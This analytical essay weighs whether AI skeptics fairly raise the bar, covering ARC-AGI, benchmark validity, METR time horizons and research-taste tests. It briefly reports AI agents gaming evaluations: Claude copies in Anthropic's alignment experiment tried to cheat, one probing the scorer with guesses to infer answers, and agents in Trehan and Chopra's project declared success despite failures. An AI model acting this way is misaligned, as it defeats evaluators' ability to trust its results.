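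Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves. The ARC Prize foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because it thought AI would need far more exploration even when it won. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels in the more generous setup, and acknowledged that its expectation was wrong for leading models. It could have insisted that Astra had won in the wrong way, but it responded as a progressive program does when a prediction fails, writing that "Astra clears this bar".

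The foundation also changed a rule in AI's favor. In March it had said that its official scores would not use a harness, meaning extra software that manages a model's input and memory. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 scored much higher when it could retain its reasoning and compress long conversations. The foundation now publishes results both with and without such features. This is fair to the companies, but GPT-6.2 Astra has two scores, 100% and 70.3%, and people on either side can quote the one they prefer when arguing about whether AI has passed.

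The series does have a stopping rule. Chollet wrote in the o3 announcement that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is better than no rule, though it leaves open how long designers must try before giving up. The first version lasted about five years, the second a year, and the third six months, which suggests that such tasks are getting harder to find. Three versions are too few for a forecast, but a skeptic should take the trend seriously.

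The fourth version will test whether AI can create new ideas. Faisal says the foundation hopes to launch it in early 2027. It could be more relevant to AI research than any earlier version, since the foundation has also been considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. But inventing something new isn't easy for most people. If ordinary people also fail the fourth version, it will no longer measure the gap that Chollet's stopping rule describes, and the foundation will have to explain what a pass or a failure means. That would come closer to moving the goalposts than anything in the first three versions.

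### How much a passed test should change a skeptic's mind

Some arithmetic helps to separate a fair revision from a convenient one. Suppose a skeptic is 80% sure that AI lacks a certain capacity. The skeptic names a test and gives AI a 10% chance of passing if the capacity is missing and an 80% chance if it is present. AI passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the capacity is missing is now

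(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.24 ≈ 33%.

In 100 such cases, AI would pass 8 times without the capacity and 16 times with it. Since AI would have the capacity in two-thirds of the passes, the skeptic should now think that AI probably has it.

Suppose the skeptic then says that the test was easier than it looked, and that AI had a 60% chance of passing even without the capacity. The calculation becomes 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.16) = 75%, so changing this one number leaves the skeptic nearly as confident as they were originally.

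The new number may be right, but the skeptic needs a reason for it other than the pass, which the calculation has already used. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example. The first two versions of the puzzles store colors as numbers, and the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think without telling it which number stood for which color. In its reasoning, the model still correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. Its training data had evidently included plenty of ARC-AGI material. This evidence is independent of the pass because it would have counted just as much if the model had got the puzzle wrong. It justifies raising the 10%, but not necessarily to 60%, since a model that has learned the color code may still have to work out a rule that wasn't in its training data.

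A skeptic who finds such evidence only partly convincing should only partly revise the estimated chance of passing the test without the capacity. If the skeptic sees a 50% chance that the test was easy to pass without the capacity and a 50% chance that the original 10% estimate was right, the revised estimate is 35%. The skeptic's confidence then drops noticeably, to 64%.

The revision also makes failures weaker evidence for the skeptic's view, which skeptics can forget. If AI had failed the test, the skeptic's belief would have risen from 80% to 95% under the original numbers, but only to 89% under the revised ones. If a pass is weaker evidence than the skeptic first thought, a failure usually is too. A skeptic who dismisses a pass therefore has to discount any earlier failures on the same test.

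### Telling learning from evasion

Patel, the ARC-AGI puzzles and the arithmetic suggest some questions to ask when a skeptic raises the bar:

- Has the skeptic said which earlier claim was wrong? Patel has. If AI passed a test that the skeptic had called decisive, the skeptic should also be less confident in the conclusion than before.
- Is there evidence for the new requirement apart from the fact that AI met the old one? Work that models still do badly is evidence of this kind. A feeling that the test "can't have been measuring the real thing" isn't.
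- What would show that the new requirement is wrong, or that AI has met it? Chollet's foundation publishes a test and a scoring rule each time. Patel's X, Y and Z give nobody anything to check until he fills them in.
- Does the skeptic treat AI's failures on the old test with the same suspicion as its success?
- Is there a point at which the skeptic would stop? "When AI can do 95% of knowledge work jobs" is such a point, even if people will argue about the last few percent. A skeptic who can't name one may still be right about AI, but no result could ever change that skeptic's mind.

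## The counter-charge that benchmarks stop measuring what they were built to measure

Skeptics who are unmoved when AI passes a test usually say that the test didn't measure the ability in question, or no longer does. Psychologists have long had the same argument about tests of people. They can't check a test of anxiety or intelligence against a better instrument, the way one can check a ruler against a better ruler. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way around this in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. In their account, a trait gets its meaning from a theory that connects it to other things, some of which people can observe. For example, if the theory is that anxious people sleep badly before exams, people who slept badly should score higher on a good test of anxiety. Each prediction that comes true is evidence that the test measures anxiety.

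A failed prediction is harder to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl gave three possible explanations: the test doesn't measure the trait, the theory is wrong, or the study was badly designed. The same three apply when a model matches professional engineers on a coding benchmark but does poorly in an engineering job. The benchmark may be a bad test of coding, coding may matter less to the job than people thought, or the comparison may have used the wrong tasks. A skeptic who says "the benchmark is invalid" has picked the first explanation and needs a reason to reject the other two.

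In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a practical check. Tests of the same trait should agree even when they use different methods (convergent validity), and should agree less with tests of other traits (discriminant validity). If a shyness questionnaire agrees better with an honesty questionnaire than with friends' ratings of shyness, it may mostly measure how people fill in questionnaires.

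### How a score comes apart from an ability

One cause is present from the start. A benchmark's makers have to grade thousands of attempts, so they choose tasks that software can grade. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes METR's tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. When METR's researchers graded agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, performance dropped substantially. Benchmark tasks can also be too simple. METR (July 2026) noted that benchmarks for AI research often don't reflect work at the frontier. Agents might solve textbook problems well and still be unable to improve algorithms that companies have already optimized heavily.

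Training then makes the difference between clean tasks and real work matter more. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best on tasks where a computer can recognize success. Those tasks are also easy to put in a benchmark. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, with the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks that are harder to verify may not have seen the same speedup. The models can do the tasks in the benchmarks, but once developers have trained specifically for coding, people can infer less from a coding score about how a model will do on other work than they once could.

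Answers can also leak into training data, which is more serious than a model having seen similar puzzles, as Gemini 3 Deep Think had. Researchers can check for leaked answers directly by writing new questions of the same difficulty. A model that memorized the old answers will do worse on the new questions.

Finally, scores reach a ceiling. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a survey of sixty benchmarks which found that nearly half were saturated, the older ones more often. A saturated benchmark can't be used to distinguish a good model from a better one. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had passed nearly every task in the set. This gives skeptics little support, since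 a ceiling can hide progress as easily as exaggerate it. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that her own January forecast had been much too low.

### Studies of many benchmarks at once

*Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 benchmarks. As Zhu reports, it found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, so nearly half gave readers no evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. It also found that 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

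Missing evidence doesn't make a benchmark invalid. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity directly, using Campbell and Fiske's idea. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that had technical problems or whose scores varied too little between models. For each pair of the remaining benchmarks, they measured how similarly the two ranked the models.

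Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. Results on individual questions showed the same pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted which questions a model would get right, first assuming that two benchmarks measure one ability and then assuming that they measure two. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Assuming two abilities improved the score by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. By this measure, two reasoning benchmarks differ from each other slightly more than a reasoning benchmark differs from a knowledge benchmark.

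Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format had twice the weight of sharing a concept in predicting how similarly two benchmarks would rank models (0.275 against 0.138). When they classified format only by whether a language model was the judge, its weight rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer made the rankings more similar.

They also looked at individual benchmarks that seemed to be mislabeled. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias.

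These results support the skeptics' general complaint, but they have limits. Desai and colleagues left out tasks that take more than one exchange, so they didn't test the long agent tasks that matter most for AI research. They also didn't control for general ability. If better models are better at everything, reasoning and knowledge scores will rise together even if each test measures what it was built to measure. Some benchmarks also passed the check. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were clearly distinct from tests of whether they refuse harmless ones, as their designers had intended.

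Zhu studied general ability using scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The data cover 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results are based on those. Zhu tested in two ways whether the four "economic" benchmarks measure anything that the others don't.

The structural test looks for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. Zhu found one dominant factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a group of their own. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either a single overall ability or several. Using several abilities predicted the economic scores modestly better with linear methods, which fit best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The same gain appeared for the eight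 other benchmarks. So the scores reflect more than one ability, but the economic benchmarks did not stand out in either test.

About half of the variation in the dominant factor goes with release date, since newer models tend to be better at everything. That makes it hard to use leaderboards to argue about a single missing capacity. Leaderboards mostly leave out the abilities that skeptics care about, like choosing a research question, so a critic of the skeptics who points out that nearly all scores rise together has not shown that those abilities are keeping up. Zhu's results also mean that calling a benchmark "invalid" is an incomplete criticism. A benchmark can fail to measure a separate ability and still help predict how models do elsewhere, so critics of a benchmark need to say which kind of failure they mean.

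### METR's time horizons

The benchmark at the center of this argument is METR's. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length means how long a skilled person needs. The AI itself may take much less time. METR has people attempt its tasks, takes an average of their successful times, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks several times each. It then fits a curve of the form

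log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance that the AI succeeds and *t* is the human time. A better model has a higher α, and β is how fast success falls off each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is where the right-hand side equals zero.

METR published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's findings that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that METR included much longer tasks than before, which deals with the ceiling,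 and some tasks that call for judgment, on which models still fall short of people.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of how hard it is for AI. They used METR's previous set of 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems, and replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve. Overall, human time predicted difficulty well, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look like the same tenfold jump on METR's chart. This affects how to read the older part of the chart more than the recent part, and Nguyen and Fithian write that they don't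 challenge the exponential growth.

The human times are uncertain, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

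So there is good reason to doubt that "a working week" is exactly right, but much less reason to doubt the growth. Neither of these checks can show whether the tasks resemble a researcher's job. That would require data from people doing the job.

### OpenAI's delegated tasks

OpenAI published data of this kind on November 18 in *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use coding agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In March they had finished 23% without help.

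The average hides large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. A computer can usually test whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs, so AI doesn't do well at every task whose answer a computer can check. The difficulty of the task evidently matters too, even in programming.

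Delegated tasks are also not a random sample of research, because researchers hand over what they think an agent might manage. If they became bolder after March, agents improved by more than the figures suggest, and if they just got better at picking suitable tasks, agents improved by less. OpenAI wrote in an earlier *Research acceleration* report, from September, that overall research progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of agent use.

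### Naam's argument and the replies to it

AI models have a time horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks, but at OpenAI they have only about a 50% chance of completing a three-hour task. Naam (2026) bases his argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* on this gap. He uses Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and converts each model's score into a METR time horizon. He then compares these horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use the same models internally. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, he estimates a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes.

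Naam blames the gap on benchmarks being weighted toward tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If so, forecasts that extend METR's trend to the automation of AI research rely on the wrong trend.

One of his three objections is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point. The conversion adds uncertainty, especially for long tasks, since METR called its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable until it extended the task set. But a large gap remains without any conversion. METR's figure of a working week is about 40 hours. If that is its usual 50% figure, and OpenAI's agents reach 50% below three hours, the gap is still about fifteenfold.

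Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That can't explain the factor of 33, because that number compares OpenAI's models on benchmarks with the same models at work, but it could matter for how close anyone is to automating AI research.

The third objection, that some of the tasks are impossible, is stronger than it sounds. A researcher may ask an agent for something that nobody could do, like fixing a result that was wrong to begin with. If 15% of delegated tasks were like this, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's success rate seems to fall slowly with task length, from 80% at 12 minutes to 46% at around three hours, so a small correction to the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If we apply METR's formula to those two points and leave out the impossible tasks, the 80% horizon rises from 12 minutes to about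 50, and the factor of 33 falls to about 8. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. The 15% is only an illustration, but it shows how much Naam's figure depends on impossible tasks, which benchmark designers try to eliminate but researchers can't avoid in real work.

Impossible tasks might also explain the slow growth at 80%, because they cap the success rate however good the models are. At lower success rates, OpenAI's agents seem to have improved quickly. On the same rough curve, going from 23% to 46% means the horizon doubled about every three months, close to METR's 3.6 months. This is weak evidence, because it rests on very few numbers and assumes that researchers kept delegating similar tasks. But it suggests that the two sources may show similar rates of progress, even though they differ on the length of the horizon.

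METR and OpenAI also measure task length differently. METR warns that its two-hour tasks are ones a new hire or outside contractor could do in two hours. An OpenAI researcher who knows the codebase would need less time, so a task that counts as three hours at OpenAI might count as a day or two at METR. If insiders are five times as fast, this difference alone reduces a factor of 15 to a factor of 3.

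A skeptic can reasonably reply to both points that a researcher's job includes noticing when a request makes no sense and knowing the codebase. If agents always work like new hires, that is a real shortcoming, even if they lack context rather than skill. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, METR's test may be a good measure of what a capable newcomer can do on a well-defined problem, but the theory that this is most of what a researcher does has failed. METR never made that claim, but many people who share the chart read it that way, and Naam's data are good evidence against that reading.

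### Epoch AI's own work and Anthropic's alignment experiment

Hong's November trial of models on Epoch AI's own work checks a benchmark more directly. Graders scored each piece of work by hand against the standard for Epoch's employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models are roughly tied on Epoch's capabilities index. If the index captured everything that matters for this work, they should have scored about the same, so the 17-point difference counts as a failed prediction. The ranking could differ on another organization's tasks.

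The trial also shows what the index misses. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to have models check their own work. But two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. No model met the standard on any task, though the best model averaged 82%, and reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

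Anthropic's experiment of April 2026 followed an AI-made research result out of the laboratory. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the problem, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one to tell which of two chat responses is better. It stands in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between teacher and student that a training method recovers:

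(trained student − weak teacher) / (student's full ability − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could be right 80% of the time, a score of 0.5 means the student is right 70% of the time.

Two human researchers worked on an open research problem for seven days and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five more days, proposing hypotheses and running experiments on their own, and scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

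All of this work used small open models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training system, the improvement was half a point, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic suggested that the copies of Claude tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with. On new kinds of task, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in code. Some copies also tried to cheat, including one that worked out the test's answers by submitting different guesses and watching how the score changed.

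A skeptic can fairly say that the score didn't measure progress on the real problem. The experiment is weaker support for the claim that AI can't do such research. Many methods that people invent on small models also fail on large ones, and a fair comparison would have included testing the human researchers' method on Sonnet 4 as well. Anthropic tried only one simple way of evaluating the result on Sonnet 4, so it could have missed a real effect. It also said that the task was unusually suitable for automation because success was measured by a single number, and that most alignment problems aren't like this.

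### When "the benchmark is invalid" is an excuse

"That benchmark doesn't measure the real thing" is as easy to say as "AI still lacks something", and a skeptic can say it about any test. The complaint becomes useful when it names a fault that someone could look for:

- If answers leaked, scores should fall on new questions of the same difficulty.
- If developers trained for the test, models should do worse on unfamiliar tasks that need the same ability.
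- If the tasks are too clean, scores should fall when experts grade the whole piece of work, as METR found.
- If the test has hit its ceiling, models with equal scores should come apart on harder tasks.

Each of these claims can turn out false, and then the skeptic should accept the score. For example, if models do equally well on new questions, the skeptic should stop claiming that the old ones had leaked.

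It also matters whether the objection came before or after the score rose. The skeptics' record on METR's chart is fairly good. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, already discussed whether the results would carry over to real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* came out in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Both appeared before the measured horizon reached a working week in November, so the objection was not invented to explain that result away.

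An early objection can still be a bad one. Calling every benchmark invalid in advance, for example, identifies no flaw in any particular test. A late objection can be good if it brings new evidence. Naam wrote after the scores had risen, but he used figures from inside the companies that could have contradicted him. If OpenAI had reported that its agents finish 90% of three-hour tasks, his argument would have failed. He also wants the companies to publish more data, which could prove him wrong.

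The failures that skeptics cite, such as the 15% in Epoch's test of inventing new methods and the two rejected papers in the study that Kapoor co-led, need the same scrutiny. Tests of open-ended research often depend on people's opinions of what good research is. Replacing human graders with language models makes these tests cheaper, but Desai and colleagues found that it also makes benchmarks resemble one another regardless of their subject. Open-ended tests are closer to real research than coding puzzles are, but their scores aren't necessarily more trustworthy.

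OpenAI's delegated tasks will probably be the next case. Skeptics currently quote the 46% as the realistic number and regard METR's as inflated. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Anyone who accepts the 46% despite these problems will have trouble using them to dismiss the number if it reaches 90%.

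## Can "AI lacks research taste" be tested?

People who use the term "research taste" differ on which decisions it covers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI's role in the company's own research, applies the term to choosing which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. TastyBench, an early benchmark of taste, counts every open-ended decision with no obvious way to find the right answer. It also separates strategic taste (what to aim for) from tactical taste (how to get there). A system could have one without the other, so a skeptic who says that AI lacks taste should specify which kind they mean.

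### Research taste as a number

The AI Futures Model, a mathematical forecast of AI progress from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, treats taste as a multiplier:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is roughly how many experiments a company can run with its computers and coders. The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, so the top researcher gets as much out of 100 experiments as the median one gets out of 370. AI's taste rises with effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency. Each doubling raises AI's taste by a fixed number of standard deviations on the human scale, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI's taste eventually surpasses that of the best human researchers and continues to rise.

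Taste has a large influence on the forecast. Let S be software efficiency, and let β be how quickly further improvements get harder as the software gets better. The forecast assumes that

growth rate of S = research effort × S^(−β)

If hardware and throughput stay fixed and taste grows in proportion to S^m, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β). When m is greater than β, each software improvement speeds up the next, and better taste alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. One of the forecasters chose settings that give this a 38% chance.

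Those settings are partly guesses. The evidence that taste rises this way among people includes a survey with only twelve responses. By the same rule, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 45 times that researcher's taste, and nobody knows whether research ideas can be that much better.

Even so, the number is useful because a skeptic who uses it has to be specific. "AI lacks research taste" could mean that AI's taste is below 1, below that of the best researchers, or rising too slowly to matter. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal comes close to measuring taste on this scale. The best model they tested matched the best human expert with less than half the computing time, roughly what one would expect of a system with about twice the expert's taste. But they had fixed the problem in advance, so the result is about tactical taste.

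### Tests of single choices

TastyBench tests whether language models can predict which papers will matter. It uses 38 papers from early 2024 that proposed new algorithms for training language models with reinforcement learning. The papers are ranked by how fast they gathered citations over their first 15 months. A language model reduces each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results, and the models being tested choose between pairs of ideas. The benchmark compares the ranking implied by these choices with the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, didn't help much.

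TastyBench has no human baseline, and experts might do just as badly. A paper's citations depend partly on who wrote it and how well the idea turned out to work, and a one-paragraph summary includes neither. TastyBench concludes only that these models did not have superhuman taste, and says it would be risky to call them worse than people.

Anthropic tested choices from real work. It went through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Each model saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time,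 and that Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. (A blog post about the essay, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, puts Mythos Preview at 60%, but Anthropic's own figure is 64%.)

The blog post also takes a score of 50% to mean that a researcher's taste is no longer better than AI's. This doesn't follow, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. According to a footnote to the essay, the models won only about 20% of the time on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move.

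Suppose Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time after wrong turns and 20% after strong moves. If half of a researcher's decisions were wrong turns, the model would win 42% overall. It would reach 50% only if about 68% of those decisions were wrong turns, and Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that.

Anthropic acknowledges that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison with people, and uses it mainly to compare models with each other. It is better suited to that, since every model was tested on the same 129 moments. With that many moments, a rise of 13 points in five months is probably more than noise.

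The most favorable result for AI comes from P-Zero, a research group that published a measure of "experimental research taste" in October 2026. According to Hall and Myers, P-Zero found that AI outperformed the group's human experts and that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025. Hall and Myers don't describe the tasks or the experts. The finding is so close to TasteVal's that the two may be the same measurement, so they should not count as independent evidence. The measure's name suggests that it covers choosing experiments rather than choosing problems.

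TASTE is about whole research proposals. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 of them in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after talking to a partner. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal in total. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs, a researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after the discussion.

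Part of the gap between Fable 5's 60% and the researchers' 77% seems to come from the 18 pairs in which both proposals responded to the same question. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure comes from the same setup as the 60%, Fable 5 must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18, well below chance. On these pairs, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on these pairs.

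So Fable 5 may have more taste than its overall score suggests, along with a bad habit that developers could probably correct. Other models' low scores are harder to explain this way. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on tests of agents, scored close to chance, and extra reasoning consistently helped only Fable 5. This is some evidence that TASTE measures something other than general ability, though each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten points.

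SnyderBench, the political science test by Hall and Myers, assesses a study's design separately from its choice of question. Hall and Myers gave 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, then asked each model for 15 proposals for causal studies of American politics. PhD candidates and language models compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach people more about something important.

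GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost every frontier model released since January 2026 has won more often than it lost. Graders still mostly preferred Snyder on the importance of the question. Both results partly reflect the choice of opponent. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for showing cause and effect have risen since then, which makes his designs easier to beat. His questions are harder to beat because they come from highly cited papers, which are the ones that turned out well, while nobody had picked out the best of the models' proposals in the same way.

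### Tests of whole projects

A researcher also has to make a series of choices, dealing with the consequences of each one. Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to have a chain of six AI agents produce a machine learning paper from start to finish. Three attempts failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth led to a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI first authors. The problems Trehan and Chopra list include weak taste in designing experiments and overexcitement, with agents declaring success despite obvious failures.

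*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study with the two rejected papers, is the most detailed test of this kind. In its method, called shadow evaluation, an agent works on the same question as the original authors without seeing their paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data have changed so much that a model can no longer be trusted on them. The original authors gave the agent's papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

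Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did nearly all of the engineering without help. They fixed broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. In a survey before the runs, nine of eleven coauthors had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first ideas were good, and both graders said the ideas resembled their own early approaches.

The agent's problems began when those ideas ran into difficulty. In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it rejected six approaches within the first 14 hours, based on experiments too weak to rule them out. It then argued that no such detector could exist, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called "a huge leap". The agent had about 110 hours left but never changed direction.

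The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one in fifteen rounds and raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, such as hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. Researchers would need to test the reviewer's taste on good papers too before concluding that models can recognize bad research but can't fix it.

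Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge limits besides the tiny sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and after months of working on the same question, they may have preferred their own way of answering it. The agents had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The study also had no human team working on the same questions for six days with the same budget. Good researchers might also have produced weak papers in that time, although they probably wouldn't have stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, as both agents did.

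It is harder to tell whether failures come from the model or its scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools, memory and instructions. The main runs used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. A bug in it forced the agents to restart 14 times in one project and five times in the other, and they lost some context each time. Two-thirds of the coauthors who answered the survey thought the scaffold might explain a failure. A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay on the study, similarly objected that the study can't show what the model alone lacks, because budgeting time, deciding when to stop exploring and judging when work is good enough depend on the whole system.

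Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw almost all the same failures. Unlike the original agent, this one overspent early, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. They had also tried to make the OpenClaw agents explore for 48 hours before writing, and had asked Fable 5 to improve the scaffold. Neither solved the problem. A simple fault in the scaffold therefore probably doesn't explain the failures, but a much better scaffold might still prevent them.

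This distinction hardly matters for automation, since an AI company will use whatever combination works, but it matters a lot for the claim that AI lacks taste. If Opus 4.8 wrote a good paper with a new scaffold, the model would have had enough taste all along, and skeptics who cited these failures would have been wrong about what was missing.

METR has also started to use judgment tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 included a set of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). The November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which found that models can complete tasks of about a working week, added more tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, which relays MIT Technology Review's reporting, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports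 that the researchers considered none of these designs useful, though press accounts differ on this.

Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this result is more relevant than one from political science or philosophy. But even a score of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how METR's researchers would score each other's ideas under the same conditions, because professional evaluation designers probably discard most of their own ideas too.

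### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | What settles the right answer | Human comparison | How AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| TastyBench | Speed of citations | None | Poorly |
| TasteVal | Results of experiments | The best human expert | Best model ahead |
| Anthropic's next steps | A Claude model that knows the ending | Researchers' wrong turns | Won 64% |
| TASTE | Researchers' scores after discussion | 77% | 60% |
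| SnyderBench, design | Graders' opinions | Highly cited papers | Newest models ahead |
| SnyderBench, question | Graders' opinions | Highly cited papers | Mostly behind |
| Shadow evaluations | Opinions of the original authors | The standard of a top conference | Two rejections |
| METR's evaluation designs | Opinions of METR's researchers | None reported | None useful, by one account |

Much of the disagreement comes from using different human baselines. Anthropic compared its models with researchers at moments when the researchers had gone wrong, while SnyderBench used a leading scholar's successes. The same model could easily beat the first baseline and lose to the second. A claim that a model is "better than a human expert" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which expert, at what moment, and with how much time.

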